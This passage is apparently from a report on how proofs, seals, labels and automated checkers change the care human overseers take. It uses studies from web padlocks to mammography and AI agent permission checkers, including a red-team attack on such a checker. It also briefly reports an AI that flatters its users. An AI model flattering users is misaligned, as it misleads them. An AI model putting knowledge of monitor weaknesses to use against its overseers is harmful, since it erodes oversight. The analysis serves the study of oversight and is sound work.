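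The experiment tested the backlash idea only weakly, though, because a loss doesn't contradict the proof. FinBot could follow a customer's preferences perfectly and still lose money in a bad market. A customer who had asked for low risk and found her savings in cryptocurrency would have more reason to feel misled by the proof.

### Other seals for AI

An earlier online study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification the most, although they understood seals for it the least.

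*Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a simple certification label raised people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels had stronger effects when the stakes were high. Their interviews suggest that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a model's performance are harder to address.

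A 2020 study of website seals by Adam and colleagues, which Tausch and colleagues cite, offers one explanation for the mixed results. It found that a seal raises trust in a site that seems somewhat doubtful, but adds nothing once the site seems trustworthy enough. An established bank's AI adviser may already have seemed trustworthy enough without a seal.

A label can also change people's opinions of a system without changing how much its advice influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Of the 2,610 participants, those who read a warning about this behavior trusted the AI slightly less and were less inclined to use it again, but the warning had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label saying only that the system was an AI did not measurably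 change even participants' opinions of it.

### Reading more into a mark than it covers

In the late 1990s, the American and Canadian accountants' institutes offered online shops a seal called WebTrust, which covered a shop's business and security practices but not the quality of its goods. Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, gave 106 accounting students a case about an online company. The seal did not make the students any more confident in the company's business and security practices, but even with their accounting background, it made them think its products were better. Perceived product quality mattered most to their willingness to buy.

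The padlock in a web browser has a narrow meaning too. It shows that the browser has a secure connection to the site, so outsiders can't read or alter what passes between them. A fraudster's site can use this technology, called HTTPS, as easily as a bank's can. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant (*It builds trust with the customers*). Only 11% chose a secure connection alone. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections, such as safety from phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

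The same people had first looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Some saw it with the padlock, some with a neutral "tune" icon that resembles a settings control, and some with no icon.

| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26–27% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |

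The padlock had almost no effect on people who didn't mention it. About 63% would have continued with the padlock there and 61% with no icon, so most of the difference came from people who noticed it. Among those who mentioned the padlock, the ones who misunderstood it were also more likely to find the shop trustworthy than the ones who understood it (88% against 75%).

These purchases were hypothetical, and a survey about trust may prompt people to look for a padlock they would normally ignore. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that measured behaviour. In Schechter and colleagues' experiment, every participant entered a password in a simulated banking task even though the padlock and the HTTPS prefix were missing. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.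 The second result is more worrying because it suggests that an accurate mark made people less safe.

Removing a familiar mark may affect trust more than adding it did. *The effects of WebTrust assurance on consumers' web purchase decisions* found that the seal made people more willing to buy, but that removing it had a larger effect than adding it. An AI company that stopped publishing proofs might similarly lose more trust than it had gained by publishing them, even for a part of its system where the proofs had never mattered much.

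### What browsers changed

Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would retire Chrome's padlock. When HTTPS was rare, the icon drew attention to extra protection, but most sites now use HTTPS, as do nearly all phishing sites, according to the post. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* notes that the FBI warned people in 2019 not to trust a website just because of its lock icon. Chrome replaced the padlock with the tune icon in version 117. Google had found that people misread the padlock, and other researchers, writing for RTÉ, also found that some people took it to mean that a site was genuine or harmless.

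Google has also moved towards warning people about insecure connections instead of marking secure ones. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS.

This removes a mark that people misread, but it may lead them to read something into the lack of a warning. In the padlock survey, 6% of people already gave the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the shop. If they took it to mean the shop was honest, they would be making the same mistake.

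### What a missing warning implies

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this inference with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

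In the second experiment, three quarters of the false headlines carried a more obvious tag, the word "FALSE" in red. The 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any tags, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With tags, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the tagged false headlines but 36.2% of the untagged false ones.

People who drew this inference were not being irrational. Let p be the share of headlines that are true and t the share of false headlines that fact-checkers tag. If the checkers never tag a true headline, the chance that an untagged headline is true is

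p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − t)).

In the second experiment, p was 0.5 and t was 0.75, so an untagged headline had an 80% chance of being true. Counting gives the same answer, since 16 of the 20 untagged headlines were true. Pennycook and colleagues use a fuller model, which allows for fact-checkers' mistakes, to show that anyone who reasons correctly from the tags should believe untagged headlines more.

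The tags still did more good than harm in this experiment. Across tagged and untagged headlines, the proportion of false headlines that people would have shared fell from 29.8% to 21%. If the effect on untagged headlines stayed the same size, the tags would have stopped helping once fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of false headlines. The effect should shrink if people know that fact-checkers catch few false headlines. But participants had read that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, and social media users have no such figure.

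Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing a third group "TRUE" tags on three quarters of the true headlines as well as the "FALSE" tags. A missing tag now meant that nobody had checked the headline, and only half the untagged headlines were true. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, while the warnings worked as well as before. A software company could similarly mark which parts of a program nobody has verified.

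### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels for AI-generated content show where an image came from, so they give people less reason to believe or doubt the claim beside it than a fact-checker's tag, which shows whether the claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and each set had six AI-generated images and six human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

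People used the labels as a sign that a claim was false. They rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the image had a label, and 82.1% when it didn't. But they also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with sensitivity (d′) falling from 0.47 to 0.41.

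Claims in the experiment were equally likely to be true with either kind of image, so the labels gave no information about whether a claim was true. Outside the experiment, they may give some. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites and had to rewrite captions to create more. But fact-checking sites tend to collect false claims, so this doesn't show how often AI images accompany false claims elsewhere.

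About three quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, but a label's popularity is weak evidence that it helps. Similarly, people's demand for verification seals did not show that the seals would change anyone's trust.

In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six AI images, and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened, a question the labels could help answer. Some participants saw three of the AI images labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019. The rise was clearer for the real photographs (0.024) than for the unlabelled AI images (0.011, which could be chance). If that pattern is real, much of the spillover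 was helpful because it raised belief in real photographs, but the study was too small to settle this.

Experiments disagree even on the direct effect of labelling. The Debrief describes one with more than 400 people in which labelling science posts as AI-generated made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

All these studies used plain labels. C2PA, an industry standard, is a stronger version that attaches a digitally signed record to a file, with details such as the tool that made the file and later edits. The signature protects the record, but it doesn't make the caption true, and a screenshot doesn't keep the record. In a study by Feng and colleagues, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw indicators resembling C2PA's confused the credibility of the indicator with the credibility of the content, much as people do with the padlock that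 marks a secure connection.

### Does a proof make overseers watch less?

None of these experiments measured how carefully overseers monitored a system after being given a proof or a signature. Tausch and colleagues measured how much money people would invest, and the label studies measured belief, sharing and intentions. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey that counts verification and certification among the ways to influence trust in AI, had already noted that it was unclear how well such methods work in practice.

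The idea that a proof of one part makes people less careful about the rest is therefore an inference. The padlock and WebTrust studies support it, since people assumed narrow guarantees covered things nobody had checked. The experiments in which people checked less, or less well, when they had a reliable partner also support it. The robo-adviser experiment gives a reason to doubt it, because a proof that people ignore can't make them careless. Professional overseers might also differ from shoppers and investors, because they may know better what a proof covers or be more impressed by it.

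A direct test could ask developers to review a series of changes that an AI agent had made to a program. Every group would review the same changes to the same program, whose memory handling had been formally verified, but the groups would receive different information:

| Group | What the developers learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about other checks |
| 2 | A colleague has checked the program for memory errors |
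| 3 | A proof rules out memory errors |
| 4 | The same proof, with a list of what it doesn't cover |

The colleague would have to actually do the check, so that all the information was true. One of the changes would contain a deliberate error that the proof didn't cover, such as deleting the wrong files. The researchers would record whether each developer caught the error, how many harmless changes she rejected, and how long she spent on the memory code and on everything else. Developers would lose real money for missing the error, because the imaginary money in the robo-adviser study gave people little reason to care.

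If developers use the proof well, those in group 3 should spend less time than group 1 on memory code and more on the rest, and should catch the seeded error more often. If they trust the proof beyond what it covers, they should spend less time on all the code and catch the error less often. Group 4 would show whether stating the proof's limits prevents this. If group 2 did just as badly as group 3, the cause would more likely be having another check than anything specific to proofs.

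With one planted error per developer, the experiment would need about 385 developers per group, or about 1,540 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who catch the error. That is about 50% more people than the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number needed, but errors would then be more common than in real work.

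One session would also be too short to show what happens as developers get used to the proof. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on calibrating trust and found no field studies. A company could run this study on its own reviewers for several months. It could then tell them about a real bug outside what the proof covers and see whether they started to recheck the memory code too. If they did, their distrust would have spread to the part the proof still covered.

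## How far should confidence in one check reduce effort on another?

A developer who reviews her work less carefully because a proof or an automated checker has covered part of it may be saving time sensibly or letting errors through. A short calculation shows how far her detection rate can fall before the proof or checker does more harm than good.

### What gets past two checks

Suppose an automated checker examines every change to a program, and a person then reviews the changes it passed. Let d₁ be the checker's detection rate and d₂′ the person's detection rate on errors that the checker missed. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity measure d′.) An error gets through only if both miss it, so the share of errors that pass both checks is

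(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂′).

The person can only make a difference to errors that the checker let through, so her detection rate on those errors is the one that matters. Her detection rate when she works alone, d₂, is easier to measure but may be too high. The errors the checker missed may be harder than average for people too, and she may look less carefully because she knows about the checker.

Suppose the checker catches 50% of errors and the person, working alone, catches 80%. Multiplying their miss rates (0.5 × 0.2) gives a prediction that 10% of errors will get through. If she catches only 65% of what the checker missed, 17.5% get through. That is much worse than predicted, but still better than the 20% she would let through alone.

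Adding the checker makes matters worse only if more errors pass the pair than would pass the person alone:

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂′) > 1 − d₂, which simplifies to d₂′ < (d₂ − d₁)/(1 − d₁).

In the example, the threshold is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6, so her detection rate can fall from 80% to 60% before the checker does net harm. If the checker catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.75, and she can relax only slightly. If it catches 80% or more, the pair cannot do worse than she did alone, even if she stops looking. The danger is therefore greatest when people mistake a weak check for a strong one.

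The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them caught 66% of the defects it missed. They needed to catch only about 6% for the pair to find more defects than a student working alone, because the robot found almost as many as that student did.

Some reduction in effort is reasonable, because fewer errors are left to find. Under the single-reviewer rule, a $2 check broke even at one error in 2,000 commands. If a checker has already removed half the errors and the person still catches 80% of the rest, the break-even point rises to one error in 1,000 commands, counted before the checker runs.

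### Harder errors and misled reviewers

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that if two methods tend to miss the same faults, more faults survive both than multiplying their average miss rates would predict. The difference is the covariance of the two miss rates across faults, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Repeating one method also leaves more faults than multiplication predicts whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others. But if each method is good at finding the faults that the other tends to miss, the covariance is negative and fewer faults survive than multiplication predicts.

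They illustrated this with an earlier experiment on two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight seeded faults. In the experiment, 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests. The readers missed 42.6% of the faults on average, and the testers missed 48.3%.

| Two checks | Faults left, by multiplying | Faults left, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
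| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Readers caught 57% of all the faults, but a second reader would catch only 43% of what the first had missed. A tester would catch 56% of what a reader had missed, slightly more than the testers' overall rate of 52%. Much of this is explained by faults involving one type of train route, of which readers missed 70% and testers 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. However, there were only sixteen faults, and in one of the two programs reading and testing had slightly positive covariance.

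Those students worked separately, so the figures reflect only the difficulty of the faults. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) also measured how a first check influences people. Twenty film readers used prompts from a computer tool that marks suspicious areas while examining breast X-rays from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers deliberately included 20 cancers that the tool missed. Nineteen other readers saw the same X-rays without the tool.

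| Cancers | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the right area (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Tool marked only the wrong area (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Tool marked nothing (9) | 46% | 21% |

Readers without the tool caught 90% of the cancers the tool marked correctly, but only 57% of those it missed. This means many cancers were hard for both the tool and the readers. Readers with the tool caught 39% of the cancers it missed. The drop from 57% to 39% is an estimate of the tool's influence.

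Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the lack of a prompt as reassurance, much as people believed headlines that had no warning tag. The readers knew from earlier sessions that the tool was very sensitive. Four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the tool had missed the usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed many more.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. But the group with the tool included twice as many radiologists, the most qualified readers, so skill probably doesn't explain its lower detection rate. The gap also remained after they excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays.

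People don't always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first reading came from an AI rather than a person. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, or the readers may have been more willing to overrule it. Final decisions were still less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

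### Moving effort instead of thinning it

A proof rules out every error of the kind it covers and no others, so a reviewer should not assume that it catches all kinds of error at the same rate. Suppose a draft program contains 100 errors, 50 of them memory errors, and the developers fix all 50 memory errors to complete a proof. A reviewer then has ten hours to check the program. Five hours spent on either memory errors or other errors catches 80% of those present, and another five hours on the same group catches 80% of what is left. Splitting the time evenly between the two groups would leave 10 errors in the program, while spending all ten hours on the non-memory errors would leave 2.

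| What the reviewer does | Hours on memory errors | Hours on other errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits her time, with no proof | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Carries on as before, with the proof | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Moves all her time to the other errors | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Halves her effort on everything | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22 |
| Drops only the memory review | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If she halves her effort on everything, she catches only 55% of the other errors. That is below the 60% threshold, so the program ends up with more errors than if nobody had proved anything. Dropping only the memory review saves the same five hours and leaves fewer than half as many errors. If she spends all ten hours on the other errors, only two are left. That estimate is optimistic because repeating one method brings diminishing returns. She would do better to read the code for five hours and test it for the next five.

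She may also need to allow for some chance that the proof is faulty and excludes nothing. On the same assumptions, she should spend no time on memory errors unless that chance is above 4%. At 10%, the best split is about an hour and a half on memory errors and eight and a half hours on the rest. She would probably do better to spend that hour and a half confirming that the proof checker ran on every module than rereading the code, since Cryspen's build settings had skipped some.

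The randomised MASAI trial tested a similar reallocation in Sweden's breast screening programme. An AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms, as is standard. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that the workload fell by 44.3%.

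In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, fewer human readings did not lead to more missed cancers. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that, among 105,934 women, cancers came to light between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. The trial report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), concludes that screening programmes may consider adopting AI support. One radiologist still read each low-scoring examination, so the result does not show that the AI could have cleared them alone.

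The same reasoning applies to improving the first check. The two-check formula assumes that people act on everything the first check catches, but a film reader can dismiss a correct prompt. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, therefore use separate human miss rates for cancers that the tool marks and cancers that it misses. Their example uses invented but realistic numbers:

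| | Easy cancers (90%) | Difficult cancers (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, when the tool marked the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses, when the tool missed it | 18% | 90% |

Overall, the readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth of its current level would lower that figure to 18.7%, because the readers usually find easy cancers with or without a prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, although those cancers are only a tenth of the total. Even with a perfect tool, the readers would miss 16.6% unless they also became less likely to dismiss correct prompts.

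### What testers added to the automated checker

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows a comparison of d₂′ with d₂ for people who supervise an AI agent, which is rarely possible. The checker blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the checker missed. The other counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
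|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only 5.2% of the 116 that the checker missed. The checker alone caught 89.0%, and adding the testers raised that to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%.

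With only six catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the misses were unrelated, six or fewer catches would occur less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats each command as separate evidence, and Anthropic's post doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If a few commands accounted for most of the checker's misses, the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

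The testers saw ordinary permission prompts and did not know about the checker, so trust in it cannot explain why they did worse on the commands it missed. The table shows that people and the checker tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked harmless to both. Developers who know about a checker might catch even fewer of its misses, but the loss would be small because the testers already caught few. With d₁ at 89% and d₂ at 13.6%, the checker would be a large improvement even if everyone stopped reading the prompts.

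With the checker in place, a person's review of commands like these stops six dangerous commands instead of 143, so it is worth about 1/24 as much. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each dangerous command that runs costs $5,000, reviewing a command saves 68 cents on average without the checker and about 3 cents with it. A developer's time is probably better spent judging whether she consented to a command, which the experiment didn't test.

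The rate also needs measuring again whenever the checker changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the checker with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This left people with a partly different set of errors to find, and they might be better or worse at spotting them.

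### Counting the same evidence twice

If two checks tend to miss the same faults, people who assume the checks are independent will overestimate how many faults the pair catches. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, and the tests and the checker each pass 20% of faulty changes and all sound ones. When a change passes both, a developer who assumes independence puts the chance of a fault at 0.4%. If the tests and the checker miss exactly the same faults, the chance is 2.2%, and she may cut her own checking too far.

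The radiologists made the mistake of treating related evidence as independent when they used the AI's X-ray predictions, which is called correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to find out when correlation neglect makes advice harmful.

In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging the clues they have. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI has five clues and the person has four of them, λ is 0.8.

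The model measures how informative a source is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what the person knows before seeing any clues, τH the precision of her clues and τA the precision of the AI's. Working alone, she has an average squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τH). If she uses the AI's advice as though it were independent, her average squared error is

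1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The first term is the error she would have if the advice were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Suppose τ₀ and τH are both 1, and the AI is half as well informed as she is, so τA is 0.5. Without the advice, her error is 0.50. The advice reduces it to 0.43 if the overlap is 0.2, but raises it to 0.53 if the overlap is 0.8. If she allowed correctly for the 0.8 overlap, her error would be 0.49, so the advice does contain some new information, but double counting more than cancels the benefit.

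When less than half of the AI's information is old news to the person, advice always helps in this model, however weak the AI is. When the overlap is more than half, advice makes her worse unless

τA > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH).

With an overlap of 0.8, the AI's advice helps her only if its precision exceeds 1.2, so it must be more precise than she is. In this example, once the overlap passes 0.75, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the person with the AI.

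The model assumes that correlation neglect is the only mistake people make. But people often give an AI too little weight, which can partly protect them because it also reduces the weight they give to evidence they count twice. Training that only persuaded them to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to future work. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap directly.

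### Pairing a reliable check with one that may be perfect

Safety engineers have the same problem with pairs of machines. Two programs that do the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that multiplication becomes valid if one of the two might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in a way that matters.

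The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults, and it was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, the pair can't fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does. Then

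probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB.

The multiplication is valid only if, once pA and pB are known, the main system's failure on a given demand is independent of whether the backup is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it is, because whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. But with two ordinary programs, a failure by one suggests that the demand is difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

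In practice, assessors don't know pA or pB, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. If the main system fails a test, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a shared fault makes both systems fail, so the pair's probability of failure becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With C at one in 100,000, pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the pair fails on about two demands in 100,000. Even if both pA and pB were one in 10,000, the total would still be about one in 100,000, because nearly all the risk would come from C. More effort on either system would then be largely wasted, and engineers should look for shared faults such as a mistaken requirement.

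A human reviewer can take the place of the main system, but pA must then be her miss rate when she knows about the other safeguard. Suppose she misses 20% of errors when working alone, and there is a 1% chance (pB) that a proof is imperfect. Multiplying these gives a bound of 0.2%. If the proof makes her relax until she misses half of all errors, the bound rises to 0.5%, and if she stops checking, it rises to 1%. Even 1% is far better than 20%, but these bounds cover only failures that the proof is meant to exclude. For any other failure, pB is 1 and the bound is her miss rate. Because a specification can be wrong, Littlewood and Rushby treat a valid proof as evidence for a low pB, not as a guarantee of perfection.

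Littlewood and Rushby describe an airliner whose designers had relied too much on one safeguard. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one in use produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning system discarded its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. Investigators recommended letting the separate device raise the alarm at any time.

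The main objection to the method is that nobody knows how to estimate pB. Littlewood and Rushby interpret it as the share of imperfect programs among all the programs that the same development process might have produced, but only one such program exists. They consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for well-analysed software, but admit that engineers have no experience making such estimates.

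Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, cite their earlier finding that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests doesn't make perfection more likely, because the run could equally mean that the program has a tiny failure rate. They also hold that an assessor's beliefs about the two systems won't be independent, since a failure by one suggests that the whole problem is hard. Littlewood and Rushby, by contrast, hope to absorb such doubts in C.

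Zhao and colleagues propose replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate below some small number ε. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in its lifetime. If ε is one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has at least a 99% chance of never failing, which for practical purposes is as good as perfection. If pB now stands for the probability that the backup is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

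ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

This claim is easier to support with tests, but the guarantee is weaker. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is about 11 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for possible perfection before allowing for shared faults.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead bases the estimate on how similar systems have performed in use. For verified software, that record would include HACL\*, whose developers found errors in its specifications twice in nine years, and Cryspen's newer libraries, where Kobeissi reported four errors in specifications or proofs. To estimate pB for a new proof, an assessor would have to decide which of the two it resembled more.

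## Which designs keep human checking effective?

Individual feedback kept monitors who worked in pairs checking in the Berlin experiments. Other designs change what a reviewer sees, when she sees it, or which decisions reach her, and each takes more time, lowers accuracy or reduces goodwill.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's answer first tend to anchor on it, so one remedy is to have them answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other cognitive forcing functions, which are design steps that make people think when they are making a decision. Medicine already used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

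In the experiment, 199 people in the United States saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the one with the most carbohydrate and suggested another. Some people chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. Others waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. People in the comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, in some cases with a confidence percentage.

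| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

With the forcing designs, people were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so these results give no reason to prefer having people judge first over using a delay or a button.

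Forcing did not raise accuracy over all the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That gap is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing suits an AI that is often wrong. With an AI that erred on one meal in twenty, forcing would gain about one right answer per hundred meals and lose about five. It could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

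The designs also take time. A developer who waited 30 seconds before each of 200 permission prompts would lose 100 minutes. People tended to like and trust the AI more in the conditions where they performed worse when it was wrong, so an employer who chose the most popular design might choose a bad one.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people above and below the middle of the scale about equally to find the right ingredient. But it reliably helped only those above the middle to get both the ingredient and the best replacement right.

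### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose a company uses the tree for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

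| First person | AI | Cases | Who settles it | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | They agree | 720 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | They agree | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Second person | 144 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Second person | 64 |
| | | 1,000 | | 928 |

The tree is right 92.8% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI alone. It requires 260 extra human judgements, and nobody rechecks the 20 cases in which the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

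Berger and colleagues applied the tree to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, fake videos, hotel reviews and other subjects. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's answer as advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with advice, the tree improved accuracy by 8 points for the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. Companies could save their best experts for the disagreements, where they help most.

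Advice did worse because people held on to their first answers. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Having people judge first can therefore replace overreliance with underreliance. If the company's staff behaved like this when given the AI's answers as advice, they would be right in about 845 of the 1,000 cases, fewer than the AI alone.

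The second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the people who received advice. The tree therefore did better mainly because the second person sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. On these averages, always siding with the AI would have settled disagreements equally well. If the example used these rates instead of 80%, the tree would be right about 885 times, which is more than with advice but fewer than the AI's 900.

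The tree can be a worse choice when the overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree reached the right answer 11.9 percentage points less often than people with advice and 17.2 points less often than people with no AI. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. By those figures, the tree stops being the better choice once accepting a wrong AI answer does about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

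The tree would also do badly at deciding which of an agent's commands to approve. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 dangerous commands that the automated checker blocked. If a second tester had settled those disagreements and done no better than the first, the tree would have blocked about 24% of all the dangerous commands, while the checker alone blocked 89%. But a tester who knew that the checker had objected might have read more carefully.

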